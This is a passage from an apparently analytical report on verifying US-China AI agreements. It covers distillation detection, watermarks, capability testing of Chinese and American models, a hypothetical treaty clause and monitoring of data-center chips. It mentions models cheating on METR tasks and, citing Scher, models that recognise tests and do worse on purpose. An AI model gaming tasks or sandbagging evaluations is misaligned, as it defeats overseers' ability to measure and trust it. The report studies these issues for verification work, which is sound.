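Such papers are the best public evidence of distillation that does not come from the accusers. They show that the practice is common and that a few thousand good answers can be worth collecting. The smallest of Anthropic's three totals, 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, is 30 times as many. The papers do not show how much distillation contributed to China's leading models. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

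### Why the accuser holds the evidence

A developer in Beijing can distill an American model without a special building or imported equipment, so satellites can't detect it. The requests and answers pass through the American company's computers, so the company has records of the accounts, payments and times. Even an American intelligence agency would normally have to ask the company for them.

The company has good reasons not to publish these records, since they contain customers' data and would show distillers which habits gave them away. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's interpretation of records that can be ambiguous. The September advisory's warning signs include accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum usage, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA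 warns* (2026). A legitimate business that runs automated software day and night would show some of the same signs.

Even perfect records cover the answers only until they leave the American company. They can show that someone working for Moonshot collected 3.4 million answers, but not whether Moonshot trained a model on all of them, used some to compare products, or threw them away.

A finished model's answers may not prove that its developer deliberately copied another model's outputs. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a screenshot soon spread in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of the answers he analysed, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But the web contains a great deal of text that Claude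 wrote, and a developer who collects web pages in bulk will pick some of it up by accident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly pointed out the lack of evidence for his accusation. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had bought restricted Nvidia servers, and sales records could help to settle that claim.

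Researchers have tried to replace such clues with a measurement. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a detector that scores each suspect model and classifies it as distilled if the score passes a threshold. The detector was right in 65 of 76 cases (85.5%) among models the researchers had set up for the purpose. With the same threshold, it was right in only 15 of 28 cases involving real-world distilled models. The researchers also tested the detector when the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates, since it may then misidentify another company's model as the teacher.

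### Does the model recognise the text?

Membership inference estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training on a text raises the probabilities of the words in it. The tester compares how well the suspect model predicts the text with how well models that weren't trained on it do. Common phrases cause false positives because any good model predicts them well. If the test wrongly flags 1% of unseen texts, running it on a million of them will produce about 10,000 false matches.

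*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study published in October, found that checking one text at a time does not work at all for detecting distillation. In its tests, combining the results from many texts and comparing the suspect model with others trained for the study separated the distilled models from the independent ones perfectly.

The number of comparison models limits how sure the tester can be. The strongest possible result is that the suspect scores higher than every independent model. With M such models, an innocent suspect would do this by chance once in M + 1 times, so 19 comparison models can bring the probability of a false accusation down to 5%, and 99 can bring it down to 1%. The researchers trained their comparison models in the same way as their suspects, but nobody is likely to do that 99 times for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

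Disguising the copied answers makes the copying harder to detect. When the researchers trained suspect models on paraphrased answers, the scores fell between those of the distilled and independent groups. Training new comparison models on paraphrased text solved the problem, but a real tester would first have to guess how the suspect had altered the answers.

Later training can also hide signs that a model has seen a problem before. One test is to give a model the first part of a mathematics problem and check whether it can complete the rest word for word. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of a set of 500. DeepSeek used that model as the starting point for one of its distilled versions of R1. According to *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), the distilled version and a related model did so for only 0.2% to 3.4% of problems, depending on how much of each problem they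 were given. The paper raises the possibility that distillation removed the ability to recite the problems but kept the benefit of having seen them.

The most sensitive tests need the exact probabilities a model assigns to text. Anyone can obtain these from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. Moonshot promised to publish K3's parameters, whereas the leading American companies keep those of their best models secret. American testers can therefore examine Chinese models more closely than Chinese testers can examine American ones. This may be why the Commerce Ministry relied on American companies' own reports for its counter-accusation.

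### Marks planted in advance

The owner of a dataset can plant a mark in it, such as an invented sentence that appears nowhere else. If a model later assigns that sentence a much higher probability than similar invented sentences the owner kept private, the model was almost certainly trained on the data.

The owner of a model can mark its answers instead. In a typical watermark, a secret key determines which possible next words the model slightly favours. Readers don't notice the watermark, but the key holder can detect it by counting the favoured words, which appear more often than they would by chance. A model that trains on many marked answers may pick up the same preferences. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes such a watermark, found no meaningful loss of quality in 6,000 pairs of answers in several languages.

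False positives are much easier to measure for texts than for models. The TextSeal researchers checked their detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found that its error rate stayed within the promised limits, but nobody has a million models known to be independently trained. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) reports no false detections among ten such models, which shows only that the true error rate is probably below 26%. If the rate were 25.9%, all ten would pass with a probability of 0.741¹⁰, or 5%. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 1% would take 299 independently trained models and no false detections.

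The result also depends on the key. When the researchers tried 100 keys on each model, almost all gave the right answer, but one wrongly flagged 18 of 30 innocent models. An accuser who chose the key after seeing the suspect model could make almost any model look guilty, so a fair procedure would require the accuser to register the key beforehand with someone both sides trust.

In *Watermark Basins* (2026), a detector for models distilled from a watermarked one wrongly flagged about as many models as its threshold predicted. Even with a predictable error rate, false accusations would be a problem for a treaty. If a monitor tested 200 models, 10 of them distilled, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of innocent models, it would accuse nine or ten innocent ones. Even if it also caught all 10 distilled models, about half its accusations would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the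 false accusations but miss more distilled models.

Watermarks cannot help detect copying of answers that a company gave before it began marking them. The accuser also cannot easily prove a match to Beijing, because revealing the key would show distillers how to remove the mark.

### Records that an inspector can rerun

A developer could also keep a record of how it trains a model, signing and dating each entry as it goes. At regular intervals it would save the model's parameters and compute a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data) for each batch of training text. An inspector could later pick some intervals at random, load the saved parameters, repeat the training on the recorded text and check that the result matched.

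Suppose a developer forged 10 of 1,000 intervals. An inspector who reran 50 of them would have about a 40% chance of picking a forged one. Rerunning 300 would raise the chance to 97%, but would take almost a third of the original computing power. An honest rerun can also differ slightly from the record, because AI chips do not always round numbers the same way. If inspectors set a narrow tolerance for these differences, they would accuse honest developers, but with a wide one they might miss a small amount of extra training data.

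The larger weakness is that an accurate record of training data can still conceal distillation. The record shows which text went into the model, but a paraphrased answer from Claude looks like any other text. A developer could also distill Claude into an undeclared model, then use that model to write training data for a declared one. The declared model's records would still be accurate. To rule this out, a monitor would have to account for all the developer's chips.

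The inspector would also see the developer's training data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Running confidential tests at a neutral facility might reduce the risk of exposing them, but both governments would first have to trust the facility.

### Proving that data was not used

A monitor may need only one strong match to show that a developer used a text, but has to rule out every copy, translation and paraphrase to show that the developer did not.

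*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) attempts this harder task. Two models that were not trained on a set of texts tend to rank them similarly by how easy they are to predict. Training one of the models on the texts makes the rankings less similar. The method therefore treats closely matching rankings from the suspect model and a reference model as evidence that the suspect model was not trained on the texts.

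In this test, a false positive means clearing a model that did train on the text in question. The researchers tried the method on Wikipedia text with a model of 410 million parameters, and avoided false positives only when they set one of the method's adjustable values above 0.6. They could find that value because they also had a version of the model that had trained on the text. An inspector of Kimi K3, which is nearly 7,000 times larger, would have no such version for comparison.

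The method also covers only the texts that the tester supplies. Anthropic could test K3 on the 3.4 million answers it traced to Moonshot, but not on answers it never noticed. Even a developer that publishes all its training data may not know everything in it. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 removed test questions from the data for the later stages of training, but not from the much larger collection they used at the start. *How Much Is Left Matters* searched all the training text of Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, for a 15-word passage from each of 346 mathematics problems and found 183 of the passages. Some of the matches may be coincidences, but a developer who honestly promised that the model had never seen those problems would probably have been wrong.

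### TikTok's data and algorithm

Congress worried that the Chinese authorities could obtain the records of TikTok's American users or alter the algorithm that chooses which videos each person sees. In April 2024 it ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the American business or face a ban. Trump repeatedly delayed the ban during negotiations. In January 2026 TikTok announced a new company to run the American service, and Trump thanked Xi for approving the deal.

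The American cloud computing company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15% of the new company, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了* (2026). *TikTok launches new entity to avert US ban* (Nkhwashu, 2026) describes how TikTok says it will protect the data and software.

| Item | Commitment | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Stays in Oracle's cloud in the United States | Outside experts, who audit security against published standards |
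| Recommendation algorithm | The new company retrains and tests it on American users' data inside Oracle's cloud | Oracle, which hosts it |
| American versions of the apps | Continuing review of the source code | Oracle |

These arrangements give inspectors specific things to examine. The data is on known machines, so an auditor can ask for a list of who may open it and compare that list with the access records. Oracle's engineers can check the code for instructions that send data abroad. A senior American official had promised that the copied algorithm would also be continuously monitored for malicious use, according to Reporter.gr's *Oracle*.

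Oracle's custody does not cover any copies of the data that ByteDance made before the transfer. Some information must also keep crossing the border, because TikTok's global companies still manage advertising, e-commerce and the links that let Americans see foreign videos and reach foreign viewers. Oracle owns part of the business it checks, so it is not a neutral inspector.

Critics worry most about the algorithm. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, believe that ByteDance still owns the original and has licensed it to the new company. The licence could forbid the new company to remove controls that serve Chinese censorship rules, and retraining on American data might not remove a bias already in the software. They want the new company to publish the licence terms and let independent researchers test which videos the app recommends.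 A code review would probably miss such a bias, because a trained system's preferences are in its learned parameters rather than in readable code. Licensing may have made the deal easier for Beijing to accept, since ByteDance did not have to sell its most valuable software.

In August 2026 the White House ended its ban on TikTok on government devices, saying that the shift to American investors had removed the threat, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026). China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) quoted experts who saw this as a sign that the earlier restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, but the White House did base its explanation on the change in ownership rather than on audit findings.

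Oracle can be held to its promise about TikTok's data because it still has the data. A company that sells a model's answers loses control of each answer once it is sent. If China promised not to train models on those answers, an inspector would have no particular machine or file to check. Beijing could more usefully promise to close the resellers that supply Chinese developers with access to American models. Resellers have to be findable by customers, so American investigators could look for them, try to buy access and count how many were still operating.

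## Model capabilities: testing released models and estimating unreleased ones

Anyone with a copy of a model can test what it can do, whatever data it was trained on. American government testers download the weights that Chinese companies publish, but outsiders can test the best American models only through services that the developers control. Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists.

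### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. In 2025, it first tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Later that year, CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%, but Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems. CAISI judged Kimi to be behind the leading American models but did not say by how many months.

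CAISI first estimated the gap in months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model about level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

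| Test | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 46% | Not given | 63% | 79% |
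| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad-level science problems | 74% | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics tests | Solve school competition problems | 96–97% | 96–99% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

To combine such scores, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called Item Response Theory. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

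p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models, giving equal weight to each field of knowledge. On its scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

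### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The table suggests that the two estimates differ because DeepSeek's report did not include the hacking puzzles, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2, which account for most of V4 Pro's deficit. In science and mathematics, V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6.

CAISI has a good defense of its choice. It fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, and it kept PortBench private so that developers could not train models on the tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used are also unpublished, though a few outside parties may have seen them. High scores on public tests may partly reflect training on the same or similar questions.

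But the estimate of eight months depends heavily on a few tests. The mathematics tests no longer separate the leading models because all of them score above 90%. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip exports to China, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask for an independent check. Publishing PortBench would allow such a check, but it would also let developers train on the test.

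Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Independent estimates also vary. The machine learning engineer Sebastian Raschka uses a fixed version of a public index, because its publisher keeps changing the tests in it. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high to the publication of the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). Most other open-weight models were two to six months behind. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro to customers on 24 October and published the weights on 5 November, so counting from the customer release would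 cut the lag to 52 days.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported longer estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the article suggested that the gap could reach nine months as Washington restricts chip rentals and American companies make distillation harder.

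A test by the Israeli company A Security, on the other hand, put two Chinese models at the top. The company built new web applications with hidden security flaws, so no model could have trained on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM 5.3 found 86%, and none of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did better than GLM. Each set of applications had 14 flaws, so DeepSeek found only one more than GLM. The test ran every model inside A Security's own hacking software, which may suit some models better than others, and it included no Anthropic models.

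How far China lags behind the United States in AI could decide how much the United States can offer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. On that view, a lead of 64 days would allow a pause of about two months, and a lead of eight months would allow a pause of eight months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that fears, many of them ill-informed, about China's other advantages influence American decisions more than test scores do. If so, a more precise estimate of the lag would not make Washington much more willing to bargain over it.

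### Testing a rival's model without asking

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so the Chinese companies could not see its questions, limit its use or substitute a different model. To check that its copy of GLM-5.2 worked properly, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's tests and got matching results. Private companies can also test models on servers they control. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy of Kimi K3 that the security company hosted itself.

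Testing the largest models requires expensive equipment, though a government can easily afford it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full version needs at least 70 chips and the compressed version at least 18. Compression can reduce a model's ability, so testers need to say which version they used. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a moderately compressed form because Z.ai appeared to serve that form to customers.

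Kimi K3 shows how much harder it is to test a model without its weights. Moonshot had promised to publish them by 27 July 2026, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of the way K3 was hosted, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI ran only some of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability was based on one benchmark and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

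ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32% on it, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

Beijing could restrict this access. Since 16 October 2026, China has required companies to register exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models, according to Inc. Russia. The outlet could not establish whether the rule covered K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published that model's weights three weeks after the rule took effect, so the rule has not ended publication. The rule does not apply to weights that companies had already published, and Beijing could not recall those copies.

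Chinese testers have a much harder job because they would have to use a service run by the American company, which can see and refuse their requests. Public versions of American models also have filters that block many requests about hacking. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' external filters switched off, which a Chinese institute could not do without the companies' help.

Because Chinese companies publish their models' weights, Washington could check a promise about those models without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Beijing would need access to check the same promise about American models. For released AI models, unlike in the Cold War, the United States is the harder country to watch. But Chinese companies publish weights for commercial reasons, so Beijing could ask for something in return for letting them continue.

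### Models that stay inside the company

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, accompanied by *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Outsiders could not test the model or download its weights, so they learned what it could do only because OpenAI chose to tell them.

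Mathematics suits such a disclosure unusually well because a reader can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reported OpenAI's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

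A mathematician can confirm that a model's proof is correct, but can't tell from it how many theorems the model failed to prove, how much computing each attempt used or how much people helped. OpenAI also decided which manuscripts to publish. If it had released none, its buildings and electricity use would not have revealed that the model could do new mathematics.

An outsider can try to estimate an unreleased model's capabilities from the chips a company owns. Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses all of them for one 90-day training run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 16-bit precision. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The training run could have been this large, but the company may have used the chips for something else. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that better algorithms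 may greatly increase what developers can achieve with the same amount of computing.

Another method is to extend the trend in released models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5 on CAISI's scale. GPT-5.5 came about eight months after GPT-5 and was 460 points above DeepSeek, which implies that American models gained nearly 60 points a month. If a company improved at that rate and kept its best model secret for six months, the secret model would be about 345 points above its last release and would solve about 88% of the tasks that the released model has an even chance of solving. The estimate assumes steady progress, so it would miss a breakthrough, which is what a rival government would worry about most.

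Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones also leave out unreleased models. If American companies hold back better models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true American lead is larger than estimated.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that testing cannot work when development is entirely secret, because testers need the model. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find hidden projects. An employee might tell a government that a company has a powerful new model, but employees can be mistaken or exaggerate, and the government would still have no test score to compare with a limit.

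### Different answers from the same model

Measurement is still imprecise even when the developer cooperates. METR, an American research group, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

The figures differ in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, passing without doing the task as intended. The horizon is shortest, at about a day and a half of work, if cheating counts as failure, and longest, at nearly seven working weeks, if it counts as success. Both may be right for different purposes. An employer wants to know how much honest work the model can do, but a security agency may care more about its ingenuity in getting round the rules. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could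 not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The software around the model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that presents the puzzles and passes back the model's moves) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models, but somebody trying to find out what Astra can do would choose the higher one.

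Moonshot's own results for K3.1 Pro show a similar effect. On a test called GDP.pdf, the model scored 34.6% without tools and 85.7% when it could write and run Python programs, according to ITHome.

### Why a score is a minimum

Testers use prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, which is called elicitation. They can try only some of the possible methods, so their best result is a lower bound on what the model can do:

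best score with the methods tried ≤ best score with any method

Small changes in method can noticeably change a model's score. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other testers, probably because it uses different software and limits how much text a model may process on each task. CAISI also did not remove the refusals that developers train into their models, although people who have the weights can.

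The number of attempts matters too. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. If it is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success. Real networks would be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

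A model may also become more capable after the test. Its users can connect it to better tools, and anyone with the weights can train it further. Inc. Russia reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for K3.1 Pro and estimated that this made the model weaker than closed models at finding security flaws. Someone else could later train the model on similar material, and a test done at release would not measure the effect.

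Finally, a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may refuse more requests in the test, or do worse on purpose. Scher cites 2026 safety documents from Anthropic and Meta to show that models are becoming more aware of tests, and says that the field lacks testing methods that stay reliable when a model recognises a test. Testers can make tasks look more realistic, or examine the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but neither method can prove that the model did its best. A developer could also train a model to score badly on purpose.

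For these reasons Scher, like earlier researchers at the same institute, argues that nobody can currently put an upper limit on a model's capabilities. A high score still proves that a model can do something dangerous, if the tasks are realistic and the scoring is sound. But a government that promised to keep its models below a limit would be relying on low scores, which prove much less.

### A clause on paper

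A treaty clause about capability would have to specify the model, the test, the threshold, the tools and the date. In Scher's example, an agreement would allow a new model only if it scored below some limit on tests of AI research. Here is an invented clause about hacking: "Until 2030, neither country will allow a company to publish the weights of a model that scores above 35% on ExploitBench."

The limit would have allowed Kimi K3, which scored 32%. ExploitBench has 41 tasks with up to 16 milestones each, or 656 in total if every task has all 16. On that assumption, K3's score is equivalent to about 210 milestones, and the limit is just under 230.

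Suppose that in March 2028 a Chinese company publishes a model after a Chinese institute has measured it at 33%. CAISI downloads the model, measures it at 37% and accuses China of a breach. The difference is only about 26 milestones, and both institutes may have worked honestly. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 was 21.4% on 8 July 2026 and 24% in the joint study with Britain on 23 July, a difference of 17 milestones.

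When the two sides compare their methods, they find that CAISI allowed the model 300 messages per task and switched on an optional feature called AutoNudge, which the Chinese institute had left off. The clause doesn't specify either setting, so each side can claim to have followed it. Naming the test in the clause doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. Moonshot reported a score of 74.7% for K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, more than twice what the British and American institutes had measured for K3. The new model may be much better, or Moonshot may calculate the score differently. Under the invented clause, Moonshot's own score would put the model far over the limit.

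After this dispute, the negotiators could write a more precise clause. The two governments' planned exchange of testing practices might help them agree on some of the settings.

| Part of the clause | More precise wording | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact published file, identified by its hash | Whether the company is responsible for versions that strangers train from it |
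| Test | A fixed version of ExploitBench, with new tasks that each side keeps secret until the test | Whether the other side's secret tasks are fair |
| Threshold | An average of ten runs above 35%, with scores from 32% to 38% counted as inconclusive | How to treat a model that scores 37% on every occasion |
| Tools | 300 messages per task, AutoNudge on, no further training | Whether the limit means anything, since an attacker can ignore all three conditions |
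| Date | One test before publication and another a year later | Whether a higher score in the second test shows a breach or merely better tools |

Under the new wording, CAISI's 37% is inconclusive and China has not broken the agreement. CAISI then trains the model on a few hundred examples of successful attacks and measures it at 44%. The Americans say the training brought out an ability the model already had, and that criminals would do the same. The Chinese say CAISI taught the model something new, and that with enough training almost any large model would exceed the limit. Both arguments are reasonable, and researchers have no agreed way to separate bringing out an ability from adding one. If the clause forbids testers from training the model further, a company can publish a dangerous model that needs only a little more work, but if it allows unlimited training, no company can be sure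 of complying.

The clause also treats the two countries unequally. American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so a ban on publishing weights would have little effect on them. Beijing would probably want the limit to cover models that companies use internally or sell as a service. To check that, American companies would have to let a rival government test their best models for weaknesses with the filters switched off, and give it some assurance that it had seen every model.

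Even if both governments agreed that China had broken the rule, they could not undo the breach once people had copied the weights. The test would therefore have to come before publication, when the developer still controls the model and testers need the developer's permission. Scher suggests treating a score only as a reason for further investigation. The invented clause could require a company whose model scored above 32% to delay publication for 60 days while testers from both countries repeated the measurement together on the same computers.

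## Proposals for checking what a data center computes

A model that never leaves its developer's servers still has to run on chips, and chips also have to process its training data. If those chips, or devices attached to them, kept reliable records of their work, the two governments could check promises about data and models through machines that inspectors can find and count. This is the main reply to the view that the governments can check only each other's hardware.

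Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) work through this idea in detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The five, three of whom are at RAND, an American research organisation, drew on interviews with 18 experts. Their methods cover rules on models, data and code wherever somebody uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They chose to watch chips because electricity has many other uses, and algorithms and datasets take up very little space.

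A monitor must confirm that the declared uses of the chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. A country could defeat it by making a false declaration, by declaring something forbidden and hoping that nobody notices, or by running secret jobs, either on known chips or on chips the monitor doesn't know about.

A careful cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected. If a monitor would catch 90% of false declarations and 80% of secret jobs on known chips, but only 20% of hidden data centers, the cheater will build a hidden data center and have a 20% chance of being caught, however good the other checks are.

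### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could meet both goals on its own, so one layer can back up another.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records that the chip makes of its own work | Attackers have often broken such features |
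| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Researchers can't yet confirm a whole program from samples |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and similar readings, combined with reruns of declared jobs | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report a violation | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Employees whose answers contradict a declaration | Some people lie well |
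| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The layers that rely on people need no new technology, so governments could set them up first. They work best on large projects, such as GPT-4, for which OpenAI named 287 contributors, and Gemini, for which Google named 1,254. An anonymous website gives little protection to an employee whose government may be watching his screen, so Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement require companies to send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the other side has secured. If all the visits are equally long, the company can't tell who reported something. The layers that rely on people will weaken as AI systems take over research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

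### Inside the chip, on the cable and at the power supply

Many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to stop a chip from starting with system software that the approving party has not signed. The signed software could make the chip keep records, so that attestation would cover what a chip has run as well as where it is. A company that wanted to train a model would state where in the chip's memory the model's parameters and the training data would be. The system software would compare this statement with the code and the movement of data, then sign a certificate recording which code and data produced which model. The chip would also count its certificates in storage that the owner can't alter, so that a missing one could be detected.

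Researchers still have to work out how the software would recognise parameters or data that an owner had disguised. The chips are also not secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between Washington and Beijing, each side would also have to trust chips designed by the other side's companies.

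A network tap avoids that problem because it is a separate device that copies a random sample of the traffic between chips or servers. The monitor takes the sample to computers that both sides trust, reruns small pieces of the program there and checks that the results match the sample. The monitor then checks whether the traffic as a whole fits the declared job.

A tap between neighbouring chips would capture the most information, but those links carry terabytes a second over proprietary connections, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to fit one. Links between servers are easier to tap, but a tap there misses everything that happens inside a server. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can keep only a small share of the traffic. The operator must also leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys. Baker and colleagues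 call the last step, confirming that the chips ran only the declared program, an unsolved problem.

An analog sensor can be as simple as a meter on a server's power supply. Power use reveals little about what chips are computing, so the monitor also needs the owner's records of declared jobs and must rerun random parts of those jobs. If the results match the records, the monitor checks whether the declared jobs are big enough to explain the sensor's readings.

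An owner can cheat by exaggerating the declared jobs. He can list the same job twice, declare answers that he could predict without running the model, or submit code with extra steps that his chips never performed. Baker and colleagues think the extra steps would be the hardest to catch.

Sensors can also expose secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that someone who reads a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can sometimes extract the data the chip is processing. Averaged readings avoid this danger but give the monitor less information.

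### Ten thousand chips for thirty days

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a set of chips add up to the work those chips could have done. The total is:

Work done = number of chips × rated speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a job achieves in practice. If a company runs 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP.

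The monitor can count the chips and the hours, but utilization is much less certain. Baker and colleagues estimate that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. Suppose the monitor has narrowed the range to 30–50%.

| Utilization | Work done in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

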